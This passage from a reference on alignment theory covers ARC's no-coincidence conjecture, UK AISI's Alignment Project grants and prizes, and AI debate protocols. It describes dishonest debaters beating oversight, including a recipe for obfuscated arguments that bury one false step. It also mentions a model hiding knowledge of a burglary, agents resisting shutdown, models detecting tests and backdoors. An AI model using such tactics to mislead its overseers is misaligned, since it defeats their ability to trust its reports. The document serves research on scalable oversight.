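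The extra assumption is that one can choose f so that at least some fixed fraction of the mistakes fail the second test. If each round removes a tenth of the remaining mistakes, 22 rounds reduce an error rate of 1% to just under 0.1%. But every round can make the advice longer and the verifier slower. ARC saw no particular reason to believe the assumption, but found the stronger conjecture plausible if the advice length and running time are allowed to grow in this way. If they grew very slowly as the error rate fell, one could push the error rate below 1 divided by the total number of circuits, so V would make no mistakes and NP would equal coNP.

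ARC says that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, and the person who proved the amplification result leans the same way. As evidence for the conjecture, Neyman reports that small circuits chosen at random from those satisfying P have an obvious structure that explains why they satisfy it. But some small circuits should still satisfy P by chance, so this is weak evidence about large ones.

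### Do random reversible circuits look random?

The calculation of e^(−2ⁿ) treats a random circuit as a random shuffle. In 1996 Gowers showed that random reversible circuits share many statistical properties with random shuffles, and he later conjectured that no efficient test can tell the two apart.

The statistical side is well supported. Gay, He and colleagues (2025) proved in *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* that fairly shallow random circuits are almost *k-wise independent*, which means that their outputs on any k inputs look like k different random strings. Even k = 2 is enough to show that P is rare. The expected number of matches is 2ⁿ, and if pairs of outputs are almost independent, the variance is also about 2ⁿ. By Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds how often a quantity strays far from its average, the chance of no matches is then at most about 2⁻ⁿ,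 or about 1 in 1,000 for n = 10. This is far larger than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵, but it is small enough to make the two readings of the 99% equivalent for large circuits of this type.

It is much harder to settle whether an efficient test could tell the circuits from random shuffles. One possible shortcut was a 2004 conjecture that four-wise independence is enough for shuffles built from simple local steps to defeat every efficient test. *When Simple Permutations Mix Poorly* (Dujmovic, Pelecanos and Tessaro, 2025) refuted it with an explicit counterexample, which extends to k-wise independence for any fixed k. The counterexample is specially constructed, so it doesn't refute Gowers's conjecture about ordinary random circuits. *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba, October 2026) still called Gowers's conjecture "wide open". Proving it would also prove that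 there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and hence that P ≠ NP.

### The conjecture in late 2026

By early December 2026, nobody had published a proof or a refutation of ARC's conjecture. In the main follow-up, *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) tried to bring the conjecture closer to AI by asking when a neural network with random weights behaves like a random function. They met the same obstacle as ARC's early drafts. With ReLU, a popular activation function (the function each neuron applies), a random network's outputs for different inputs become more similar as the network gets deeper. Using an approximation for very wide networks, they proved that the outputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages to zero over normally distributed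 inputs. The function tanh meets both conditions, and so does ReLU after subtracting a constant.

They then stated a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs, and said they were "agnostic" about whether it is true. The coincidence in this version is that no input made up of 1s and −1s produces an output that is negative in every position. As printed, this version seems to fail for a trivial reason. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of an all-negative output, so the expected number of inputs with all-negative outputs is one. If the outputs are close to independent, about 37% of random networks have the property by chance, and no verifier can accept all of those while rejecting 99% of random networks. Considering only the first n/2 outputs would fix this, because the expected number would then be 2^(n/2).

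### Five tests, and two questions from AISI

The history of ARC's conjecture suggests five tests for a problem: whether it defines its terms, whether it has a trivial solution, how it relates to known problems, whether theorists could settle it either way, and whether it matters to people who do not share the motive behind it. Two of AISI's questions do very differently on these tests. One is to remove a factor from a bound on prover-estimator debate or prove that the bound is tight. The other is whether truthful explanations form "smaller" manifolds, presumably smaller than those formed by false ones. A manifold is a curved surface, possibly with many dimensions, inside a larger space.

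The order of words like "all" and "some" is part of a problem's definitions. ARC requires one verifier that works for all circuits. If each circuit could have its own verifier, that verifier could have the right answer built in. The question about the bound takes its definitions from an existing theorem, but the manifold question has almost no definitions. The space might consist of sentences or of a network's internal activity, and "smaller" might refer to dimension, volume or something else.

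Without definitions, trivial solutions are easy to find. Someone could represent explanations so that all the true ones map to a single point, and the answer would be yes. They could do the same with the false ones. The bound leaves less room for trivial solutions, provided that any improvement to it keeps the theorem's other guarantees.

When theorists know how a question relates to other problems, they can judge how hard it is likely to be and which tools to try. ARC, for example, could describe its conjecture as a much weaker form of NP = coNP. Anyone working on the bound can start from an existing proof and try to improve it. Someone has to define the manifold question before theorists can relate it precisely to other problems.

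The bound does best on the fourth test, because either answer would be an ordinary theorem. ARC's conjecture does worse than it first appears to. If NP = coNP, the conjecture is true, so an outright refutation would prove that NP ≠ coNP and therefore that P ≠ NP. ARC also suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because those axioms probably cannot rule out that some circuit satisfies P by luck. When AISI asked for a proof, it was therefore asking for the outcome that ARC considers least likely. Theorists have a better chance of refuting the conjecture under a standard unproved assumption, or of finding a particular verifier that nobody can break.

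The problems rank differently again on the last test, which is whether they interest theorists who don't work on AI. A verifier for heuristic arguments would interest logicians and complexity theorists who never think about AI. Cryptographers have their own reasons to study random reversible circuits. For example, Canetti, Chamon and colleagues use an assumption about these circuits in a scheme that hides how a program works without changing what it does. A tighter bound on prover-estimator debate matters mainly to people who already care about debate.

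### What a clean statement can lose

A problem can pass all five tests and still not serve the alignment goal that motivated it. ARC wants explanations of trained networks so that it can detect when a network behaves abnormally and estimate the risk of rare, harmful outputs. The conjecture is only that short advice exists, and finding it could be hopeless.

Cryptography shows how large that gap might be. In *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, a former ARC intern who had criticised its programme explains why he partly changed his mind after talking to Aaronson. He came to think that explaining a circuit could require both proofs and statistical arguments, as ARC had claimed. But he still expects any sufficiently ambitious version of the principle to fail, partly because encryption can hide the reason for a circuit's behaviour from anyone without the key. This need not refute ARC's conjecture,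 since the advice could contain the key, but it would be a serious problem for anyone who had to explain the circuit without the advice.

ARC concedes that a verifier might satisfy the conjecture with advice that doesn't describe the circuit's structure in any natural way, and thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than false for an unsatisfying reason. A refutation could also be unsatisfying, because V has to succeed on every circuit that satisfies P and might fail only on a few strange circuits that no training process would ever produce. Dunbar and Aaronson write that a refutation would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that we should expect them inside AI models, but a refutation of this kind would show neither. ARC says a refutation might lead it to change direction, which would be an overreaction in that case.

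One commenter on ARC's post suggested guarding against this by proving that the abstract conjecture implies the concrete result ARC wants, and sketched a version about language models that predict text unusually well. Another doubted that even this would help much. A model predicts text well largely because it has learned many facts, such as that "Obama" usually follows "Barack", and a full explanation of its performance would consist mostly of those facts. Recognising that an output is catastrophic, and convincing other people of it, would be as hard as before. ARC has since spent more of its effort on estimating what networks do, as in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), where the test of a method is whether it beats sampling.

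The manifold question carries the opposite risk. Its wording is vague, but AISI has good reason to want to know whether a true explanation differs from a false one in a way that a machine could detect without already knowing the truth. A theorist could define "smaller" as "of lower dimension", choose a convenient space and prove a theorem within a month, and AISI might still be no closer to an answer.

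## Grants, workshops and prizes that recruited theorists

AISI posed questions for theorists and also offered them funding. On 30 July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project with over £15 million from an international coalition, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The backers included Canada's AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences. This was a large sum for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024.

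Grants ran from £50,000 to £1 million. The coalition also offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits and the prospect of private investment, but these are of little use to someone who proves theorems. Theorists had more to gain from UK AISI's alignment team, which offered each project an experienced researcher to "bounce ideas off".

The fund needed newcomers because UK AISI had picked topics with few established alignment researchers to fund. AISI said on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers, that it had deliberately chosen areas "the AI safety community currently underrates". To advise the project, it recruited two theorists, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln, along with machine-learning researchers and cognitive scientists. The two theorists gave AISI similar reasons for wanting provable guarantees. Lincoln said that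 a solution has to withstand "optimization pressure", and Goldwasser said that AI is an attractive target for attackers.

### How AISI chose 60 projects

Applicants had six weeks to write up to 500 words on a problem, 500 on deliverables and a timetable, and 200 on a budget. UK AISI scheduled one week to sort the entries. It received more than 800, from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and shortlisted 101, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

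Each shortlisted team then had four weeks to write a full proposal with a "research sponsor", who helped the team plan and budget the work and explain how it would reduce risk. A separate panel made the final assessment, so sponsors did not judge proposals they had helped write. Sixty projects got grants.

About one in eight applicants passed the first stage, and about three in five of those passed the second. AISI therefore rejected most applicants on the basis of a few pages, before they had a sponsor. This was probably hardest on newcomers. A complexity theorist who has misunderstood the purpose of debate might need only an hour's conversation to fix the proposal, but AISI promised that kind of help only to shortlisted applicants.

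The terms also favoured theoretical work with predictable results. AISI wanted "clear, tangible outputs", asked how the work would meet the needs of industry or regulators, and planned to pay monthly in arrears as projects reported on their milestones. These terms suit a statistician adapting a known method better than someone who wants to spend two years on ARC's no-coincidence conjecture and can promise only attempts and perhaps some partial results.

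AISI announced the awards on 20 February 2026. The winning projects came from eight countries, and new backers had by then raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If the whole sum went to the 60 projects, they received an average of £450,000 each.

### Who won

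AISI's announcement links to a full list of awardees, but a search in December 2026 did not find it. The announcement gives no figures for how many projects are theoretical or how many leaders were new to alignment. AISI described three of the projects in the table. The other five come from Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, from Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, and from the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen.

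| Leaders | Subject | Main approach |
|---|---|---|
| Dirk Bergemann (Yale), Stephen Morris (MIT) and colleagues | Incentives and information around deployed AI systems | Economic theory |
| Ben Van Roy (Stanford) | How training can produce a catastrophically misaligned system | Mathematical modelling |
| John Duchi, Ramesh Johari and Van Roy (Stanford) | What data agents need in order to reflect people's honest preferences | Statistics and theory |
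| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli (Stanford) | Making the outcome of training more predictable | Physics, with experiments |
| Linglong Kong (Amii) | Correcting misalignment that emerges after deployment | Statistics, with experiments |
| Bei Jiang (Amii) | Measuring failures too rare for ordinary tests to find | Statistics |
| LawZero | "Scientist AI", a system meant to be safe by design | System building |
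| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping (Tübingen) | Models that can tell when they are being tested | Experiments |

The first three look mainly theoretical. The next three apply methods from physics or statistics to problems that also need experiments, and the last two build or test AI systems. None of the eight is in complexity theory or cryptography, although AISI put those fields at the top of its agenda. That doesn't show that complexity theorists were passed over for funding, because AISI picked its three examples to illustrate the range of projects, and the other five are known because an employer published news of them.

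Most of AISI's questions need someone to supply a definition, and Van Roy's project comes closest to doing that. He plans to describe in general mathematical terms how a training process could produce a misaligned system that poses catastrophic risk. If the model is good, other theorists will be able to prove things about it without first having to define misalignment.

Silverstein and Ganguli's project builds on an optimiser that Silverstein had already developed with G. Bruno De Luca. An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Many parameter settings may fit the training data equally well, and it is hard to predict which one an ordinary optimiser will settle on. The behaviour of Silverstein and De Luca's optimiser should follow a known probability distribution. The grant pays for tests on larger models, including tests of whether developers could use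 the distribution to steer training away from simple but misaligned solutions. Predictability might not be enough for that, because someone still has to know which solutions are aligned.

At least two of the eight teams already worked on AI safety. Andriushchenko and Abdelnabi run research groups on it, and Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero to develop safer AI. Bengio is also on the fund's advisory board. AISI says expert reviewers and a "moderation board" assessed the full proposals, but does not explain in its announcement how it handled Bengio's two roles. Bergemann and Morris are known for their work in economics and Silverstein for work in theoretical physics, so the fund also reached some eminent theorists from outside the field.

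### The second round that did not open

In February 2026, UK AISI and the government both promised a second round for that summer. In March, according to UK AISI, a second round was still listed as expected on the project's website. By August, UK AISI had almost ruled one out for 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

In between, much of the team that ran the fund had left or was leaving. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau also left AISI's alignment team for Resolution, the nonprofit Irving launched in June, which expected more of their colleagues to follow. These departures may be why the second round fell through, but neither AISI nor Irving has said so. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving (2026) gave family reasons for moving back to California and said he would go on advising the institute. AISI still has an alignment team. In October, UK AISI's *Current openings at AI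 Security Institute* advertised for someone to lead its work on risks from AI agents.

No similar fund has replaced the Alignment Project. UK AISI's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund that pays £50,000 to £200,000 per project, but that fund opened in March 2025, before the Alignment Project, and focuses on problems such as cyber-attacks and misuse.

The largest new sum for alignment theory went to Resolution, which received $160 million in July 2026 from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million was given outright and $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing Resolution needs. The total is more than four times what the Alignment Project awarded. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, calling it "our biggest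 AI technical safety grant yet". The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, whereas applicants to the Alignment Project waited five months between the deadline and the public announcement.

AISI paid people to work on alignment from wherever they already were, usually a university, while Resolution wants theorists to join its staff. It hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley. Resolution argues that researchers who share ideas every six months will do so very few times if superintelligence is only a few years away. Its main offer to a professor who wants to keep a university post and spend a day a week on debate protocols is a small regranting budget. Resolution also doesn't plan to train people who need a lot of mentoring, and admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers elsewhere.

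Part of the money will buy work by AI systems. In *Import AI 478*, Clark (2026) reports that a Resolution researcher used a team of AI agents to formalise the resolution of singularities, a theorem about smoothing the sharp points of geometric shapes. In about a week, the agents wrote some 600,000 lines for the proof checker Lean, at an estimated cost of $135,000. Kong and Jiang are each getting $165,000 for a year. The comparison is rough, since the theorem already had a proof and a researcher first prepared a 112-page plan with the agents' help. But it suggests that a funder with a precisely stated problem may soon have less reason to recruit a human to solve it. Resolution thinks that AI systems are still worse than the best researchers at judging which theorems to prove, and that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. If so, the theorists most worth recruiting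 are those willing to work on the vague questions.

### Other grants

Theorists could also apply to funders with broader aims. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety and planned to spend about $40 million, much of it on experiments with language models. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the survey by Hammond and colleagues, funds research on how AI systems and people can cooperate.

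ARIA, a British government research agency, backed a programme called Safeguarded AI with £59 million. It aims to check an AI system's actions against a mathematical model of the world and a specification of what counts as safe. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and in formal verification. This is a narrower invitation than AISI's. A category theorist has to accept ARIA's overall design but can contribute without taking a view on debate or human judgment.

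Schmidt Sciences makes its case to outsiders by comparing misalignment to problems they already know: the principal-agent problem in economics, legal contracts that cannot cover every eventuality, and keeping a machine under control when its surroundings are uncertain. It also warns that AI agents differ from these cases because they use tools, remember and plan ahead.

The money comes from fewer independent sources than the number of schemes suggests, because ARIA and Schmidt Sciences both backed the Alignment Project as well as running their own programmes.

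### Conferences and visits

To meet theorists in person, AISI also held an invitation-only conference in London from 29 to 31 October 2025 and contributed to travel costs. Irving advertised it on a forum for Lean users, saying he wanted more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification. Verification experts could help by making the software that safety depends on harder to attack and by formalising theorems about safety.

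The only reply to his post was the question "Why complexity theory?", which he answered with two links. One of the linked pages, from AISI, has a good answer, but the person who asked had to find it among 34 research questions. AISI explains that complexity theory could help establish when supervising strong AI systems with weaker ones has desirable equilibria, when it is impossible, and how large its errors can be. AISI also hopes theorists will find new concepts that make hard problems approachable, as entropy did for information theory.

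The London conference took place seven weeks after the first round of grants closed, so anyone who first heard of these problems there would have had to wait for the second round. The meeting's clearest product is the list of problems that Aaronson presented there and later published. But the conference did not recruit him, because he had been working on alignment since 2022 and had already presented an earlier version of the list in Oxford.

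Other meetings are even harder to assess. The Simons Institute in Berkeley, a centre for theoretical computer science, held a workshop on safety guarantees for language models in April 2025. ILIAD, a series of conferences on mathematical approaches to alignment, began in 2024. At the third, in August 2026, Irving spent 90 minutes debating Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders and a well-known pessimist. gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, records Yudkowsky's view that aligning a superintelligence is beyond the reach of today's institutions or anything close to them. Irving strongly disagreed. Theorists in the audience could hear the case against Irving's programme as well as the case for it, unlike readers of a grant call. No paper can yet be traced to the debate.

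The best account of how an outsider gets involved is *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a blog post by a statistical physicist. The physicist had known of ARC since its founding in 2021 but stopped following alignment research after 2022, when the doctorate took more time and LessWrong posts no longer interested them. At a workshop on AI and physics in New York, the physicist talked to Mike Winer, a postdoctoral researcher affiliated with ARC. Winer later gave a talk at Yale and afterwards suggested a visit to Berkeley.

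For the two-week visit, ARC had chosen small research projects to suit the physicist's background in statistical physics. The physicist found the work "astonishingly concrete" and spent much of the time at a whiteboard on combinatorics problems. ARC usually hires in a similar way, through a ten-week stay that can turn into a permanent job.

The post gives no sign that the visit has led to a paper. But it does show that a published list cannot match a reader to a suitable problem. ARC's ideas had been online for years, and the visitor had already seen some of them, but it took someone who knew both the problems and the visitor's field to find a part of the work that fitted. Similarly, Aaronson learned of the problem about summarising a model's training from Neyman, an ARC researcher, rather than from a list.

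### Prizes

A prize suits theorists who can't promise milestones, because the funder pays only for what they produce. People without an employer can also enter, whereas the Alignment Project required every applicant to name an organisation.

ARC held a contest in early 2022 on a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge. The physicist's post gives the example of a model that predicts what a bank's security camera will show. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model might predict normal-looking footage even though it has information about the burglary. The problem is how to train the model to report that information. Contestants proposed training strategies, and ARC looked for a counterexample to each one, meaning a situation in which the trained model would still give a misleading report.

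ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and gave another 24 entrants $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody solved the problem. There was no formal statement to prove or refute, so ARC's researchers had to judge each entry, and contestants could not be sure beforehand what would count as success. The physicist, who did not mention entering, had found the problem sensible as philosophy but could not see how to turn it into experiments on real models. In ARC's later contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, entrants estimate what a neural network does, which is a more measurable task.

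The AI Alignment Awards, which announced their winners in 2023, offered up to $100,000 for progress on each of two problems. One was goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but makes it behave wrongly in new situations. The other was how to design a useful agent that does not resist being shut down. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford, won a prize for theorems about shutdown. He later published a paper on the problem in *Philosophical Studies* and has continued to work on it.

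Thornley's case is the best evidence that a prize can start a line of theoretical research. He had previously worked on population ethics, and the contest gave him a problem he could directly apply the tools of decision theory to. But he also held a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety in 2023, which gave him time and colleagues, so his research can't be credited to the prize alone.

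### Cause and coincidence

It is hard to say how much of the research would have happened without these schemes. AISI's smaller Challenge Fund asked for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", but the Alignment Project's five criteria (relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the quality of the team) did not include this. The 800 applications also don't show that 800 teams had become interested in alignment, since a grant of up to £1 million attracts people who can describe their existing work in the right terms. But Jiang's methods for rare events could be useful to AISI whether or not she thinks of herself as an alignment researcher.

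Papers are not yet a good test either. AISI announced the grants less than ten months before December 2026, and theorists often need longer than that to learn a new subject, let alone prove something in it. Theorems published in 2025 came out before the grants were announced, so they can't be a result of them.

Contact between researchers has had at least one documented larger effect, which was to help bring about the merger of AISI's alignment researchers with Timaeus to form Resolution. Timaeus applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics based on algebraic geometry, to neural networks. Resolution's founders say that working together was "one of the driving factors" behind the merger. They had found that each side had something the other lacked. Timaeus might be able to tell developers when to intervene in training but not what behaviour to aim for, and scalable oversight might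 fill that gap. The London conference may have helped, but Irving already knew Timaeus's work and had mentioned it in his invitation that August.

The Alignment Project should not be given too much credit for Goldwasser's recent work on AI safety. After becoming an adviser to the project, she founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to do so. RESI aims to replace a cycle of attacks and repairs in AI safety with precise definitions and mechanisms that provably meet them, as modern cryptography did for secret codes. It plans a visitor programme and working groups on subjects such as verification and incentives. This is very close to what AISI had hoped theorists would do, but RESI's account of its origins does not mention the Alignment Project,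 and Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan published a paper on undetectable backdoors in 2022, three years before the project began.

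## Debate between AI systems as a problem in complexity theory

Irving and colleagues proposed a game in 2018 in which two AI systems see the same question, state their answers and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and one system, Alice, answers Alaska while the other, Bob, answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge never hears most of what could be said about either place, because good players follow the single most contested line of argument. A player who abandons that line, for example by switching to Hawaii, loses.

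The proposal relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Whether this is true of debates before human judges is an empirical question, but Irving and colleagues proved something similar after replacing the human with a polynomial-time program, H.

### Why optimal debate reaches PSPACE

On its own, H can answer a question q only if the problem is in P, and one convincing statement x from Alice extends this to NP. If Bob can then reply with y, Alice needs a statement that survives every possible reply:

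∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1.

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". By a standard theorem, any problem in PSPACE can be written this way, with a number of turns polynomial in the length of q. So for every such problem, some judge H lets Alice force a win exactly when the answer is yes.

Counting primes shows how this works. There are six primes below 16, but Alice says there are seven. The rules make her split the range in half and give a count for each half. The two counts have to add up to seven, so at least one is wrong, and Bob picks that half. Alice splits it again, and so on:

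| Range in dispute | True number of primes | Alice's number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 6 | 7 |
| 8 to 15 | 2 | 3 |
| 12 to 15 | 1 | 2 |
| 14 to 15 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | 0 | 1 |

The judge only has to check Alice's additions and notice that 15 is 3 × 5. For numbers of up to 200 bits, the debate takes 200 rounds, and the judge still tests only one number. Bob's job is harder because he needs to know the true count for every range. The best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take around 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰. The theorem still applies because it puts no limit on the debaters' computing power.

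Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. In their only experiment, which used images of handwritten digits, the judge was a program that saw six pixels of each image. Its accuracy rose from 59% to 89% when two debaters chose the pixels. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later worked out how little of a debate a judge needs to read when the players have unlimited computing power.

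### Errors that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano tried the game with people, who debated physics problems in front of judges hired online. The judges had to pass a critical reasoning test and get at least one easy physics question wrong, which made it likely that they would need the debate.

Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. One trick was to use an ambiguous word and decide later what it had meant. To prevent this, the researchers added cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy does not know how the debate has gone since, so it cannot adjust its answer. The debaters in the experiments were people, who cannot be copied, so a teammate could stand in for the copy.

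No change to the rules stopped obfuscated arguments, and Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for making them. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true, then argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these two claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The debater then defends both claims in the same way, using new statements that are also about 50% likely. After ten rounds the argument has 1,024 end points, and only one is false. An opponent who can't tell which of the 50% statements are true has a 1 in 1,024 chance of steering the debate to the error. After 20 rounds the chance is about one in a million.

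If a judge distrusts any long argument that the opponent says contains a mistake somewhere, a dishonest debater can discredit a sound argument by saying the same about it. Two honest arguments from the experiments had about 30 steps each, with less than half written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater on it.

Barnes and Christiano could apparently build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, so the problem is not confined to cryptography. But they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors, and their examples do not show how often such arguments would work against a well-prepared opponent.

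Cross-examination had extended debate beyond PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long, but that result assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, which have polynomial-length proofs that a polynomial-time checker with access to random numbers could verify directly.

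### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues accepted this limit in 2023 and asked how much human effort debate could save within it. Their definition requires the honest debater to win with a polynomial-time strategy, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge should need only a constant number of queries to the human-judgment oracle, however long the computation is.

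In the simplest protocol, A writes out all T steps of the computation, B points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. The honest debater does about T log T steps of work. Obfuscation fails because B can redo the whole computation and compare it with what A wrote. For problems in NP, A also writes down the proof to be checked. The answer to the formal question near the start of this reference, about a constant number of queries, is therefore yes, provided that the honest debater already has the proof and the judge can use cross-examination.

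Human judgments vary, so a debate that relies on them involves chance events, which Irving and colleagues could not handle in 2018. A dishonest debater could choose the outcome of every coin flip, making each step look plausible even though the final result was very unlikely. In the 2023 protocol, A instead states the probability of each outcome. A and B then each contribute a random number, and the sum determines the outcome, so neither can rig it alone. Suppose A is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn and says there is a 3/4 chance that a human would find a serious flaw in one study. If B objects, the judge asks human raters, and A wins if close to three quarters of them see a flaw.

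This works well only if small errors do not add up. A computation is *K-Lipschitz* if changing the probability of every human answer by up to δ changes the probability of the final answer by at most Kδ. The judge then needs a number of queries proportional to K², which does not grow with T if K stays fixed. But the constant factor is so large that, even with K = 1, the published protocol requires 192 × 150² × log 100 samples of the disputed judgment, or about 20 million. The computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and a practical system could presumably work with far fewer samples.

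The more serious restriction is that the honest debater has to write out an argument that a person could check by reading all of it, which limits the problems covered. The 2018 theorem also covered exponentially long arguments. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies a similar setting with only one prover.

An AI system may have learned shortcuts that make even a polynomial-length argument impractical to write out. Suppose it reaches an answer in 1,000 steps, and justifying each step to a person takes another 1,000. The full argument then has a million steps. If debater A expands only the step that debater B disputes, the total is 2,000. But B no longer checks every step, so the problem of obfuscated arguments returns. A can give 1,000 answers, one of them wrong, without either debater knowing which.

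Two researchers who worked on the 2023 paper looked for a solution in 2024. If A claims that a number has no factors in any of a thousand ranges, B could multiply two primes of its own and ask a fresh copy of A about the product. If the copy also claims that there are no factors, B can expose the lie. But the copy might answer that it does not know. For some problems, such as certain puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, B also cannot efficiently make a similar problem with a known answer.

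### Prover-estimator debate

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, presented a protocol in which the opponent does not need to find the error. The two players have different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover splits the claim into q subclaims that would together settle it.
3. The estimator goes through the subclaims in order and gives each a probability, given how the earlier ones turned out.
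4. The prover picks a subclaim and bets that its probability is too high or too low.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 on that subclaim, with higher stakes, until the dispute is simple enough for a human to judge.

The payoff from each bet depends on how far the estimator's next set of probabilities differs from the previous one, and in which direction. In the last round, the human's verdict settles the bet.

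This helps with, for example, the false argument that RSA-2048 has no prime factors because there is none below X and none above X. The estimator can give the first statement a probability of 50%, and the second a probability of 0 given that the first is true. The whole argument then has a probability of 0.5 × 0 = 0, even though the estimator cannot locate the factors.

Longer arguments work similarly. Suppose one of 100 subclaims is false, nobody knows which, and the estimator gives each a 99% chance of being true. A prover that bets that a subclaim's probability should be higher wins 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so on average it gains nothing. A prover that knew which subclaim was false could gain, but only by pointing to it.

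The protocol also has to protect an honest prover from a dishonest estimator. If the estimator calls a true claim unlikely, it can keep lying until the human catches it, or switch to the truth and lose that round's bet. The stakes grow fast enough that the prover's win in that round outweighs all its earlier losses. But the estimator has another option when the argument is fragile. Suppose the conclusion depends on all 99 subclaims, and all of them are true. By giving each a 99% chance, the estimator can lower the conclusion's probability to 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%. That estimate is badly wrong, but the estimates for the subclaims, which are all the prover can bet on next, are almost right.

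### Stability and the main theorem

The protocol therefore requires the prover's argument to be stable. If the conclusion required only a majority of the 99 subclaims to be true, the same small errors would change its probability by less than 1 in 10⁷⁰. An argument is *(ε, ρ)-stable*, for some ρ below 1, if changing the probability of each subclaim by less than ε changes the probability of the conclusion by less than ρε.

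In symbols, let M(z) = 1 if the answers z = (z₁, …, z_q) support the conclusion. Let pᵢ be the true probability that zᵢ = 1, given the earlier answers, and bᵢ the estimator's figure. Stability means that whenever |pᵢ − bᵢ| < ε for every i,

|P_p[M(z) = 1] − P_b[M(z) = 1]| < ρε.

Errors in the subclaims have to shrink as they carry through to the conclusion. Stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the claims that humans judge. The construction uses majority votes, an idea that goes back to John von Neumann's work on error correction.

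For the main theorem, suppose that a question has n bits, that the full human-checkable argument has n^c steps, and that questions come from a fixed distribution. Suppose also that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly on all but a fraction γ of questions, and that its arguments are (ε, ½)-stable on all but a fraction γ. The theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness.** On at least 1 − 2γ of the questions, an honest prover earns at least (1 − ε)/n on average, whatever the estimator does.
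- **Soundness.** For every prover there is an estimator that holds its average payoff to at most s/n + η, where s is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is an error term that shrinks as the estimator grows.

Soundness does not require the argument to be stable or the prover to know the answers. An honest prover may lose its reward if its argument is fragile, but a dishonest prover cannot benefit from that fragility.

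If γ and η are small enough, the prover answers more than a 1 − 4ε fraction of the questions correctly in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which it moves first. For ε = 0.01, that is more than 96%. This is an average, so the prover could still be wrong on the questions that matter most. The equilibrium assumes that the estimator finds a near-best reply to whatever the prover does. To approximate this in training, developers would have to update the estimator several times for each update to the prover. The estimator must also have the prover's knowledge, which is plausible if they are copies of the same model but not if the prover is much stronger.

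The estimator is also very expensive. Its size is bounded by a constant times

q · 2^(2q) · n · d² / η²,

where d is the number of rounds. The equilibrium result needs η to be about ε/n, so the size grows roughly as n³. The protocol therefore saves work only on arguments with more than about n³ steps. Even then, the savings begin at absurdly large n. The theorem takes q to be about c(8/ε)^c. For an argument of n⁴ steps with ε = 0.1, this is more than 160 million subclaims at each level, and 2^(2q) has nearly 100 million digits. Hidden constants could change these figures, but the theorem is plainly no guide to how large an estimator a developer should train.

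Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, describe the first attempt to train language models to play the whole debate game. They report misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

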